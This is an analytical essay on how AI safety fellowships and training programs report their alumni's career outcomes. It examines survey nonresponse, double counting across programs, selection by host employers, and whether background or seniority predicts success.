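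Unlike ARENA, TARA also has a one-year follow-up of its graduates. Broeren reports that nine of 15 graduates from 2025 (60%) had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role. He describes them as both "surveyed" and "tracked", so it isn't clear whether TARA asked them or looked them up. If all 15 were from the first cohort, four of its 19 graduates are missing, and the rate for the whole cohort could be from 47% to 68%. The rate also combines jobs with fellowships, which may only be further training.

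With 15 people, even a large difference between backgrounds could be due to chance. Suppose seven had been full-time professionals and six of them had succeeded, compared with three of the other eight. The success rates would be 86% and 38%, but a difference at least that unlikely would occur by chance about one time in eight.

The 2026 cohorts will make a better test. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* (Kyriacos, 2026) reports that TARA had accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first round of the year and had room for nine more. If all 84 places were filled and 45% of the participants had full-time jobs, TARA could compare 38 professionals with 46 others. A gap of about 21 percentage points between the two groups' success rates would be hard to attribute to chance, assuming that around half of all participants succeeded and TARA followed up nearly all of them. Dividing the professionals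 further by occupation or degree would still leave very small groups.

### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research had a conflict of interest in assessing AI Safety Camp because the camp commissioned the work. But Arb didn't rely on alumni's own accounts, and it set a strict test for success.

Only 24 of about 240 alumni answered Arb's survey, so it doesn't show what happened to the other 90%. If 12 of the 24 had gone into AI safety, for instance, the rate among all 240 could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Splitting the 24 respondents by degree might also leave only six or eight in a group.

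The test for success would also distort a comparison between backgrounds. Arb's main estimate counted only people who hadn't published on AI before the camp. This is a sensible way to look for people new to the field, but it rules out many people from machine learning and hardly anyone from physics.

For example, suppose a camp has 40 physicists, none of whom have published on AI, and 40 doctoral students in machine learning, 30 of whom have. Afterwards, eight people from each group publish new AI safety research. All eight physicists count as successes. If earlier publication doesn't affect who publishes afterwards, only two of the eight machine learning students count, because the other six had published before. The success rates would be 20% for physicists and 5% for machine learning students, even though the groups did equally well. Excluding the 30 previously published students from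 the total as well would bring the second rate back to 20%, but it would then cover only ten unusually inexperienced students.

The same rule puts senior researchers at a disadvantage, because they are more likely to have published on AI already. It suits Arb's aim of measuring how many researchers the camp had added, but the result isn't evidence that beginners do better.

Arb could still split the 101 careers it looked up by background if it recorded each person's degree and field on entry. The main obstacle would be the small number of successes. Suppose 34 of the 101 participants had a PhD and eight of the 101 became new researchers. At least six of those eight would need to have PhDs before the difference in success rates was unlikely to be chance. With six, the success rate would be 18% for PhD holders and 3% for everyone else, a much bigger gap than most people would expect a degree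 to produce.

The effect of seniority might be easier to test by comparing project leaders with their team members, since the camp requires leaders to have some research experience and both groups would have worked on the same projects at the same time. But leaders also choose the topic and commit at least ten hours a week, so if more of them later worked in AI safety, their experience would be only one possible reason. Many leaders would also have published on AI before the camp, so they couldn't count as successes under Arb's main definition.

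## Research residencies and a trace of 647 fellows

Anthropic hired over 35% of the fellows in past cohorts of its research program. In ARENA's last five cohorts, the highest share with a confirmed job was 29%. But Anthropic also chose the fellows and supplied their mentors, so its figure partly reflects how often it wanted to hire people it had already selected. Fellowships that rely on other employers mostly publish either one percentage for all fellows or a list of successful alumni. Christopher Clay compiled the largest dataset on where fellows go by looking up 647 of them on LinkedIn, but it has not yet been used to compare backgrounds either.

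### What the fellowships publish

According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have joined its fellows program since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago notice for students, still quotes an older claim that over 80% of fellows in one cohort produced papers. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that later fellows were worse, since the newest have had less time to publish and Anthropic may have picked out the earlier cohort because it did well.

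The hiring figures also depend on the cohort. Anthropic reportedly hired over 40% of the first cohort, but it had planned the pilot for only 10 to 15 people, so that could mean as few as five hires. In a posting for the program's economics and policy track, Anthropic says that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. Most of those fellows probably did technical research, so an economist can't infer much from that range about her own chances.

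Anthropic says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, though this would be true of physics even if only one physicist had succeeded.

LASR Labs has taken an even wider range of people. *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open* mentions undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. It also says that 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. If that is right, no large group can have done very badly. If a fifth of alumni had PhDs, for example, at least half of that fifth must have gone on to such work, even if everyone who didn't had a PhD. But Thomas-Walters found the 90% figure only in recruitment posts, with no impact report to support it.

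LASR's papers are easier to check. Robertson (2024) told a mailing list that four of the five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at workshops or a conference. LASR Labs later reported that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. But fellows write papers in teams, so everyone on a team gets the same result. If every team had one physicist and two engineers, physicists and engineers would have identical publication rates no matter who did the work.

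Pivotal and ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, name employers instead of giving a placement rate. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* says that the fellowship's 129 alumni have gone to places such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. It also tells applicants that a strong match with a mentor "can often matter more than your overall background". Pivotal's staff have seen many such matches, but they give no figures. They also accept only about 3% of applicants, so background could seem less important to them because the fellows they select differ less in background than applicants do.

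ERA's *Alumni outcomes* is a collection of success stories. The page has 12 testimonials and names 27 alumni with their employers, less than 14% of the over 200 fellows ERA has supported. ERA is open about the selection, introducing them as "some of our alumni", but readers can't tell what happened to the rest. The list can also go out of date. It places one woman at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but according to her profile on the same page, she now works at Microsoft.

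### When the employer runs the program

OpenAI launched its residency in 2022 as a successor to its Scholars and Fellows programs. Residents worked on the company's projects for six months on full salary, with a route to a permanent job. OpenAI wanted researchers and engineers who weren't already focused on AI, and its 2023 posting asked for achievements in another field, such as highly cited publications or a large software system.

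The residency still excluded some backgrounds three years later. In Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025), the program's manager said that residents weren't pursuing PhDs in machine learning or working at other AI labs. In 2026, OpenAI was looking for self-taught engineers and for researchers in mathematics, physics or neuroscience. The program can't show whether physicists do better than machine learning PhDs if it doesn't recruit both.

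The outcomes of OpenAI's residency also aren't necessarily about safety, since a resident may go on to make the company's models more powerful. And because residents are employees from the start, counting every paid job at a lab as a placement would mean counting them as placed on their first day. OpenAI invited a former resident to one information session to describe how he had moved into a full-time role, but it would have been less likely to invite someone it hadn't kept on.

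Both companies have looked for people who might want to stay. Anthropic says a good candidate would be interested in a full-time role, and in 2023 OpenAI asked residents to be interested in joining afterwards and available to do so. This makes sense when recruiting, but it raises the share of fellows who end up at the company that hosted them.

The larger problem is that a company's preferences can affect both whom it admits and whom it hires. Suppose a lab admits 20 physicists and 20 software engineers who are equally good at research. If its managers trust physicists more, they might hire 10 of the physicists and 5 of the engineers. The placement rate would then be 50% for physicists and 25% for engineers. If the lab had also favored physicists at admission, the admission and hiring results would seem to confirm each other, but both would come from the same preference.

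A hiring decision is better evidence than an admission decision. By the end of the program, Anthropic has watched the fellow work for four months, and a bad hire costs it a salary. A mistaken rejection is more likely to go unnoticed, because the fellow may have done excellent work on a topic for which Anthropic had no vacancy. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows in finding full-time safety work at other organizations. If it published that number by background, readers could see whether other employers agreed with its choices.

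Two details make Anthropic's rate hard to compare with other programs'. It can't sponsor visas for fellows, so they must already have permission to work in the UK, the US or Canada, whereas LASR Labs helps people get visas. Visas were one of the main worries among MATS's extension fellows, so Anthropic's requirement screens out people who face a common obstacle to employment. The program has also expanded beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists separate tracks in machine learning systems and reinforcement learning. Anthropic says the people it has hired so far work on AI safety, but fellows hired from the new tracks may not.

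Outside employers play a larger part in the results of the Astra Fellowship, which the research center Constellation runs in Berkeley. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, at organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. *Astra Fellowship*, an advertisement for the program, says that 80% "landed" such roles, which would include anyone who took a safety job and later left. Both figures are for the first cohort, although Astra has run again since.

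Even at these programs, fellows sometimes go on to work with people or organizations they already worked with during the fellowship. One Astra alumnus worked with METR during the fellowship and joined its policy team immediately afterwards, according to his testimonial, copied by the grants website Granted AI. Many LASR alumni have continued working with their supervisors. The organizers of PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other fields, listed becoming a PIBBSS research affiliate as one of their fellows' outcomes.

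Outside AI safety, The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* compared fellows with unsuccessful finalists at four American fellowships, using data on more than 2,000 applicants. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than unsuccessful finalists to hold a government job in the year after the program. The difference changed over time, but fellows were still significantly more likely to work in government up to eight years after they started. Anthropic could compare its own fellows and unsuccessful finalists in the same way, and report the difference separately for people with and without PhDs. It would have to count jobs at other employers too, because it decides who gets jobs at Anthropic.

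### PIBBSS and more senior fellows

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has made the most direct claim that seniority improves results. It recruits people who study such systems, usually at PhD level or above. The first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows, including about five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics or complex systems, and three biologists. The organizers noticed that fellows with little research experience had a harder time. They became more reluctant to accept people without graduate-level experience.

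The next cohort had 18 fellows, with about three more years of research experience on average. In their retrospective on that year, PIBBSS's organizers wrote that they had done better than in 2022 at moving people into AI risk research who wouldn't otherwise have done it. Fellows were more senior again in 2024, which *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* credits with "more sophisticated and complete research outputs".

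But the program also changed each time. In 2023, the organizers brought everyone together in Prague for six weeks, asked for three reports on each project and added a public symposium. They thought the reports had helped fellows produce more. In 2024, they moved the fellowship to London, extended the time together to three months and hired a program director. Any of these changes could have improved the research even if the mix of participants had stayed the same.

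The observation from 2022 avoids this problem because it compares fellows who took the same program. The organizers gave no numbers, but they had the impression that the less experienced fellows would have benefited from more structure. The following year's project reports might have provided that structure, but by then the organizers were admitting more experienced people, so they had less chance to find out whether structure could make up for inexperience.

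PIBBSS doesn't report a placement rate for either later cohort. The 2024 retrospective lists projects by 12 fellows and highlights six as "especially salient and tangible" results. These include a biomedical researcher who moved into interpretability and an assistant professor who found a new research direction in the mathematics of learning. These examples show that people from outside machine learning can contribute, but we would need to know what the other six did to estimate how often they do.

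*Why I funded PIBBSS* explains why someone who worked at MATS gave the program $25,000. He thought PIBBSS had a decent record of helping experienced academics from outside computer science, and he named three people whose work had impressed him. He wrote that he hadn't examined how PIBBSS selected its applicants, so he couldn't have known how much of the success was due to selection.

### Who is in Clay's dataset

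For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of past and current participants in nine fellowships. He chose programs he thought could lead directly to a job, then recorded whether each person had done another fellowship.

| Fellowship | People | Fellowship before | Fellowship after | Any other fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
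| GovAI (AI governance) | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% | 25.4% |
| Talos (AI policy) | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% | 21.2% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% | 25.8% |
| Tarbell (journalism) | 21 | 4.8% | 0% | 4.8% |
| IAPS (AI policy) | 12 | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Total | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% |

Clay could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimates that they make up a third to a half of all alumni. Coverage seems to vary a lot by program. He found 218 people from MATS, about half of the 446 it had trained by the end of 2025. He also found 84 from ERA, at most 42% of its fellows, and 62 from Talos, 75% of the 83 alumni it reports. The program totals come from different dates, so the percentages are approximate.

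The missing people may also differ from the others. One reader suggested that alumni who had left AI safety might remove MATS from their profiles because future employers wouldn't recognize it, and that very senior people in the field might remove it to avoid unwanted messages. Missing the first group would make the alumni look more successful than they are, while missing the second would make them look less successful.

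### How two programs can claim one placement

At least a fifth of the people in Clay's dataset did more than one fellowship. If one of them then got a job, each program they attended could truthfully count it. Martín Soto, for example, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2023 and later took part in Astra. *Why I funded PIBBSS* uses his research as evidence of PIBBSS's success, while Astra's testimonials list him with his job at the UK AI Security Institute. Both programs may well have helped him, but adding their successes together would count him twice.

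Like TARA, other programs count a place on another program as an outcome. Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places its alumni have gone on to work, and PIBBSS's organizers mention Astra. If a Pivotal alumna joins Anthropic's fellowship and the company then hires her, Pivotal can claim an outcome before she has a permanent job, and both programs can claim the job afterwards. Constellation could also claim it, because its staff support the Anthropic Fellows Program as well as Astra.

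Counting people twice inflates totals more than rates. Suppose two programs each have 50 alumni, of whom 40 have jobs, and ten people with jobs attended both. Together the programs report 80 placements among 100 alumni, or 80%. But the alumni are only 90 different people, of whom 70, or 78%, have jobs. A funder who added up the totals would overestimate the number of people entering the field by ten, though the placement rate would be nearly right.

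Counting people more than once would cause more trouble in a comparison between degrees. Suppose eight of ten PhD holders had jobs, compared with 20 of 40 other people. A gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If all ten PhD holders had attended two fellowships and someone pooled both programs' lists, they would appear as 20 people, 16 of them with jobs. The rate would still be 80%, but the probability of such a gap arising by chance would seem to drop to about 3%.

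Clay's totals suggest that he mostly avoided this. The nine rows add up to 665, but he gives the total as 647, so he probably counted people once in the total even if they appeared in two rows. The overlap between programs is less clear, because he reports nine direct links between GovAI and IAPS although only four of the 12 people from IAPS had done any other fellowship. Either some people are missing from the IAPS row or some links count twice.

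### Whether an earlier fellowship means experience

Fifteen percent of the MATS fellows had done another fellowship first, and 7% did one afterwards. Among ERA fellows, 10% had done one before and 20% did one after. Clay concludes that ERA may come earlier in people's careers and feed other programs, while MATS tends to come later. MATS had 13 direct links with SPAR (another mentored research program), nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA, which is consistent with people using smaller or shorter programs to prepare for MATS.

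The evidence is better for what happens afterwards, because the difference between 7% and 20% is unlikely to be chance. The difference between 15% and 10% easily could be, since only eight of the ERA fellows had done an earlier fellowship.

There are also reasons besides seniority for MATS fellows to do fewer fellowships later. Those who want more research time can often get an extension instead, and recent participants have had little chance to start another fellowship.

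Earlier fellowships are a poor measure of seniority. An undergraduate who had done one would count as more experienced than a neuroscientist who had done two postdocs but no fellowships. Only five of the 31 people from PIBBSS had done an earlier fellowship, even though its typical fellow in 2023 was near the end of a PhD or already a postdoc.

Clay takes the low overall figure of 12.4% as a sign that most fellowships recruit from outside the usual series of programs. That may be true, but he also says people are less likely to list less competitive fellowships on LinkedIn. If half the people with an earlier fellowship left it off, the true figure would be about 25%.

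It's unclear whether a second fellowship is a good sign. Clay thinks it doesn't seem very efficient for over 10% of alumni to do another one. Readers replied that students often do several internships, and that some people need six months to change careers while others need three. A second fellowship could mean that someone is doing well enough to win another competitive place, or that they haven't been able to find a job.

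### How many stay in AI safety

Clay estimates that around 80% of the alumni now work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. In reply to a reader, he estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, work at frontier labs outside the safety teams. These people aren't necessarily making models more powerful, since labs also employ lawyers, recruiters and security staff.

He warns that he produced the results very quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who worked in AI safety. He had no formal definition of AI safety work and describes the estimates as "directional". Another researcher might classify a security engineer at Anthropic or a civil servant working on AI regulation differently.

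The missing profiles leave even more uncertainty. If Clay's 80% applies to all 647 people, about 518 of them work in AI safety. If the 647 are half of all alumni, the share of all alumni who work in AI safety could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If they are a third, it could be from 27% to 93%.

Clay was encouraged that his estimate matched the 80% that MATS reports for its own earlier alumni. But MATS supplied a third of the people in his dataset, so the two figures would be fairly close even if the other fellowships did somewhat worse. For example, if 80% of MATS alumni and 70% of the others worked in AI safety, the overall figure would be 73%.

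### What the dataset could show about degrees

Clay lists as an open question how people's academic backgrounds, such as computer science or policy degrees, relate to their path through several fellowships, and he thinks this would be straightforward to study with the data. This suggests that the dataset either records degrees or makes them easy to look up, but he doesn't list its fields. He shares it only with people whose requests he approves because it includes personal information, and nobody appears to have published an analysis by degree.

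Such an analysis could detect much smaller differences than an analysis of any single program could. If a third of the 647 people had PhDs and about 80% of the whole group worked in AI safety, a gap of seven percentage points between the shares of PhD holders and others working in the field would be unlikely to arise by chance. LinkedIn profiles usually give dates, so a researcher could often tell whether someone had finished a doctorate before or after the fellowship.

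Researchers would first need to redo the quick judgments about who works in AI safety. If they mistook one in ten people working in safety for outsiders, and one in ten outsiders for people working in safety, a real gap of ten percentage points would look like eight. The errors could be worse if they depended on background. An academic whose papers cover both safety and ordinary machine learning is harder to classify than an employee of a safety nonprofit, so a strict researcher could make PhDs look unsuccessful and a generous one could make them look more successful than everyone else. Having two people classify each job without seeing the person's degree would remove much of this problem, but it wouldn't help with academics who use their university web pages instead of LinkedIn.

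## Funders' and career advisers' surveys

Clay started with everyone he could find from nine fellowships and looked up where they had gone. In 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds many of the training programs, instead picked people whose careers already looked promising and asked what had influenced them. Its survey had a much higher response rate than the programs' alumni surveys, and it published more about respondents' education. But it surveyed hardly anyone who had tried and failed to enter the field, so it could report little about them.

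### Who got an invitation

Open Philanthropy wanted to survey people doing or considering longtermist work, which gives great weight to effects on the far future. Some worked on AI, and others on preventing pandemics or recruiting more people to such causes. Staff asked advisers in each field to recommend people, then applied their own judgment. Under the guidelines, advisers were to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep that person from being shut out of the field.

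The staff also mostly wanted people whose prospects, in their own or their advisers' view, had improved since mid-2017. Someone who was already a well-known researcher in 2016 wouldn't normally qualify, so the survey can't show how common senior people were in the field or whether seniority helped.

Of the 242 people invited, 217 (90%) answered. Each was paid $200, which was probably necessary because the questionnaire took about three hours. Non-response matters much less here than in MATS's 2024 survey, where 46% replied. For example, 39% of respondents, or about 85 people, had a doctorate or were studying for one. Whatever the 25 missing people had studied, the share among everyone invited would be between 35% and 45%.

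Even with a high response rate, a survey misses people who were never invited. Open Philanthropy expected to have missed many people doing valuable work, because its advisers didn't know them or had misjudged them. Some advisers also worked at organizations that the survey asked about.

### Degrees, universities and fields

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports respondents' education by number of people and by "weight", based on advisers' guesses at how much good each person's career would do. One person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with weights of 50. The last column covers the 2019 EA Survey, a much broader survey of people interested in effective altruism.

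| Background | Share of respondents | Share by weight | 2019 EA Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had or were studying for a doctorate | 39% | Not given | Not given |
| Had studied at a top-15 university at any level | 61% | Similar | Not given |
| Undergraduate study at a top-15 university | 44% | 44% | About 15% |
| Had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) | 68% | 75% | 60–70% |

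Rose made the list of top universities by averaging two world rankings. Adding the University of California, Berkeley, to the list would raise the share from 61% to 66%. STEM here includes biology and computer science but not economics, so an economist who builds statistical models would count as non-STEM.

These figures cover all 217 people, whatever they worked on. Rose sorted respondents into technical AI work, AI policy, other AI work and several categories outside AI, but doesn't give education separately for each. If half of the respondents were in the AI categories, between 0% and 78% of that half could have had or been studying for a doctorate. The sorting was also rough, because about 15% of respondents had clear interests in more than one area and many were too young for Rose to tell what they would end up doing.

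### Were people from top universities more likely to succeed?

These figures describe composition, but we can get closer to a success rate by comparing them with the EA Survey. Imagine 1,000 people who took that survey, of whom 150 had been undergraduates at a top-15 university. If Open Philanthropy chose 100 of the 1,000, including 44 from top-15 universities, it would have chosen 29% of the 150 and 7% of the other 850. People from top-15 universities would be about four and a half times as likely to be chosen. This ratio would be the same however many people it chose, as long as 44% of them came from those universities.

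The same calculation for STEM gives a ratio between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on where the EA Survey figure falls between 60% and 70%. So which university people attended seems to have mattered a lot more than whether they studied a STEM subject.

This assumes that Open Philanthropy's respondents came from a pool like the people who took the EA Survey, which is only roughly true. The bigger problem is that the outcome measures whether the advisers knew someone and were impressed by them. Suppose 100 people from top universities and 100 from elsewhere were equally promising, but the advisers knew 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Four-fifths of those invited would then be from top universities. The advisers were well connected, and two of the research institutes whose staff took part were in Oxford, so whom the advisers knew could explain a good deal of the difference.

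Rose also compares universities. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge, which have nearly three times as many undergraduates. An MIT undergraduate was therefore roughly twice as likely to appear in the survey as one from Oxford or Cambridge. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were closer to Oxford's and Cambridge's.

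MIT's rate probably wasn't due to an especially influential student group. Among groups at top universities, respondents gave most of the credit to those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, and Rose thought a group at MIT could have had much more effect. MIT teaches many engineers and computer scientists, who would be useful in AI research. But Rose divides by all undergraduates, including thousands who had never considered longtermist work, so the rates don't show how MIT students fared once they tried to enter the field.

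### Did the advisers rate scientists more highly?

People who had studied STEM made up 68% of respondents but accounted for 75% of the total weight, so their average weight was about 40% higher than everyone else's. The published results include no closer comparison of how well respondents from different backgrounds were doing. By the same measure, people who had been undergraduates at top universities did no better than the rest.

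A few respondents could have produced the whole difference for STEM. Most respondents had weights below 100, but a few had much larger ones. If 213 people, including most of the scientists, each had a weight of 50 and four other scientists each had a weight of 800, scientists would have 75% of the total weight. Open Philanthropy keeps the individual weights private, so outsiders can't check whether something like this happened.

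The weights aren't independent of background either. Staff extracted basic résumé information and career plans from the survey answers to help the advisers set the weights. One adviser then gave weights to all 217 people, relying on general expectations for most of them, and other advisers changed the weights they disagreed with. If that first adviser thought a computer science degree was a good sign, people with one would get higher weights before they had achieved anything. An adviser who considered AI the most important problem might also have favored people working on it, many of whom would have technical degrees.

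People who had done longtermist work for longer tended to get higher weights, because they had had more time to do something impressive. Staff were also less certain about newcomers and tended to assume they would be less exceptional.

Coefficient Giving could now replace these guesses with data on outcomes, because it has the 2020 answers and could look up which of the 217 people work on AI safety today. If about half of them do, a gap of 14 percentage points in that share between people who had or were studying for a doctorate and the rest would be unlikely to arise by chance. The data would also show whether the advisers' weights had predicted anything. They would cover only people who had already impressed the advisers, but would include some who later left the field or never entered it.

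### Age at first contact

Half of the respondents who gave an age had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas by the time they were 20, and 27% had by 18. On average, they thought 16 would have been the best age to hear about the ideas. These answers don't show that people who hear about them early are more likely to go into the field.

The reasons respondents gave are more useful for interpreting degrees. Many wished they had known about effective altruism before university because it would have changed what they studied. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, did change his studies after someone gave him a book about the dangers of AI in his first week at university in 2015. He added a computer science degree to his studies in cognitive science, then began a master's and a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work.

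If many people are like Hobbhahn, a machine learning degree is partly a sign that someone decided years ago to work on AI safety. Comparing people with that degree to biologists would then mix the value of the training with the value of having wanted the job for longer.

### How the question changed the answer

Open Philanthropy asked respondents about their influences in two main ways. Respondents first listed anything that had increased the good they expected to do, such as a friend, a book or a supportive family, and chose the four most important. Later, they rated 34 organizations, authors and discussion groups that Open Philanthropy had listed. Open Philanthropy scored "slightly helped" as 1 point, "helped" as 3 and "helped a lot" as 10, with matching negative scores for harm.

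The two methods gave different rankings. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they gave their own answers. Student and local groups came first or tied for first in the open answers, but fourth or seventh with the list. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth named an organization, author or group as one of their most important influences overall, then ranked a different one above it when choosing from the list.

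Rose was most suspicious of the prompted answers, since people may answer "do I like this?" instead of "did this help me?" when prompted. Training programs prompt their own alumni in the same way when they ask how much the program helped. An entrant who would never have mentioned a course unprompted might give it a good score when the organizers ask about it by name.

The most consistently important influences across the measures included the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, student and local groups, and a few well-known writers. OpenAI did much better after weighting, partly because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. A funder's opinion of which respondents matter can therefore affect which influences it finds to be effective.

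### What Open Philanthropy wanted to learn

Open Philanthropy ran the survey to help it choose grants that would support people like these and increase their number. Surveying people it already valued made some sense for that purpose. If several of them credit the same student group, the group may deserve money even if most of its members went on to do something else. Rose writes that even an influence on five respondents would be worth knowing about, because each of them could do so much good in their career. The foundation used the results alongside other evidence and didn't announce any changes to its grants in the report.

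Rose says the main limitation is that the data mostly cover success stories, with very little on people who set out towards this work and then turned away. Rose also did no significance tests and warns that many results depend on small numbers of people. Most of the influences dated from about 2015 to 2018, before almost all of the programs that now have alumni reports.

### The 2023 survey

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave over $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on global catastrophic risks, ran a similar survey in 2023. A team member describes the survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post meant to persuade more people to do capacity-building. Respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organizations, and early-career people who seemed promising. The post doesn't give their degrees, fields or universities.

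The survey reports some of the answers that 329 people gave when asked to name, without prompts, the four biggest influences on their careers.

| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
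| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 | 2% |

At most 18 people, or 5%, named the bootcamps, MATS or the online course. This isn't good evidence that such training was ineffective, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting and few people in the field could have attended it.

According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. But the team found some respondents through organizations that do capacity-building, which would probably know people they had influenced. If, for example, 100 respondents came from those organizations and 90 of them named a funded program, the rate among everyone else would be 47%. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have reminded them of programs the team funded.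 The team says it tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but it doesn't publish a corrected figure.

The post also includes accounts from nine people whose work its author admires. Five of them credit communities at Harvard, Oxford or Cambridge. Only Hobbhahn and Ryan Kidd of MATS mention doctoral study. The author says the examples are "to some extent cherry-picked", so an applicant can't infer from these proportions whether she needs a PhD or a famous university. The accounts show that several people entered technical AI safety research without first finishing a doctorate.

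### 80,000 Hours and credit for career changes

80,000 Hours, which publishes career advice and talks to people individually about their plans, used Open Philanthropy's 2020 questionnaire to help evaluate its own impact. Rose's figures leave out the people surveyed for that purpose, who hadn't necessarily met the foundation's criteria. When the main respondents named career coaching from 80,000 Hours as one of their top influences, Open Philanthropy's staff usually split the credit equally between the organization and the coach.

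Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, is one of the nine people in the 2026 post. He was probably heading for a career in finance when he had a call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge. The call convinced him that he could explore AI safety without committing to it for life, and put him in touch with people in the field. He later nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, but spent a year doing safety internships instead and then joined Anthropic.

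It's hard to say how much of this was due to the call. Nanda also credits a piece of fan fiction he read at 14, a summer program, the effective altruism group at Cambridge and the internships themselves. He already knew some of the people the adviser connected him to but hadn't contacted them.

People can name something as important to their career change even if they would have made the change without it. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, calls one of its career grants and a GovAI fellowship "very important inputs" into his career, but he thinks he would probably have entered AI governance eventually anyway. BlueDot similarly estimated that its course had sped up the careers of most of its successful alumni rather than changed their direction.

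80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* draws a stronger conclusion from such evidence, arguing that AI safety would have grown much less without active recruitment and training. It cites a Coefficient Giving survey in which over 60% of several hundred people named a specific project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. If this is the 2023 survey, its respondents included people who had not yet entered the field but were likely to.

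For *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organizations working on advanced AI whom they wanted to hire and how applicants could improve their skills. The programs they mentioned repeatedly were, in order, BlueDot's courses, the Talos Fellowship, MATS, GovAI's fellowships, ERA and Pivotal.

BlueDot's courses had expanded a great deal by 2025, which may partly explain why it came first when only five of the 329 people in 2023 had named the online course it grew out of. A course can also be a good way to learn the basics without deciding anyone's career. The leaders' list can help someone choose a program, but it doesn't show whether the leaders would hire a physicist and a self-taught programmer equally often after both had completed the same one.

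## How the outcome measure changes the apparent effect of background

Even if a program's figures are calculated correctly, they can make PhD holders appear to have done better than software engineers when the two groups did equally well. They can also hide a real gap between the groups.

### Who answers the survey

Suppose 100 PhD holders and 100 software engineers finish a program, and half of each group goes on to work in AI safety. Among the PhD holders, 60% of those working in AI safety answer the organizers' survey, but only 30% of the others do. The organizers get 30 replies from those working in AI safety and 15 from the others, so they report a success rate of 67%. Among the engineers, the response rate is 40% for both, so the organizers get 20 replies from each and report 50%.

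Publishing a response rate for each group wouldn't reveal the problem, because 45% and 40% look much the same. What matters is how much more often successful people reply than unsuccessful people in the same group:

reported odds of success = true odds × (response rate of successes ÷ response rate of others)

The PhD holders' true odds of success are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 2, so their reported odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. The same bias could also hide a gap, because if two-thirds of the engineers had succeeded, both groups' reported success rates would be 67%.

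Organizers rarely know the ratio of successful alumni's response rate to other alumni's. If alumni working in alignment were twice as likely as others to answer MATS's 2024 survey, the 78% of respondents in alignment work would correspond to about 64% of all alumni. To compare backgrounds, organizers would need this ratio for each group, which they could estimate by looking up a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

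Arb Research reports that four of 24 survey respondents (17%) said AI Safety Camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. It also gives a much lower rate, four in 249 (1.6%), which assumes that everyone who didn't respond would have said no. Most programs don't publish enough information for readers to make this calculation. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters found that only two of 17 programs published a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

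### Safety research at a university

Looking people up avoids that problem, but then someone has to classify each job. Suppose 100 people with bachelor's degrees and 100 doctoral students finish a program, and 60 in each group continue doing safety research. The organizers count all 60 of the bachelor's graduates as working in AI safety, but they code 30 of the 60 doctoral students as "academia" because their employer is a university. The reported placement rates are 60% and 30%, so the doctoral students look half as likely to stay in the field.

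Two replies to MATS's 2024 survey show why the employer is a poor guide to whether someone works on alignment. One person had returned to a PhD at Imperial and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another was a postdoc who worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Counting either everyone or nobody at a university as placed would have misclassified one of them. MATS instead asked people to describe their current work, which is better, although respondents then have to decide what counts as alignment.

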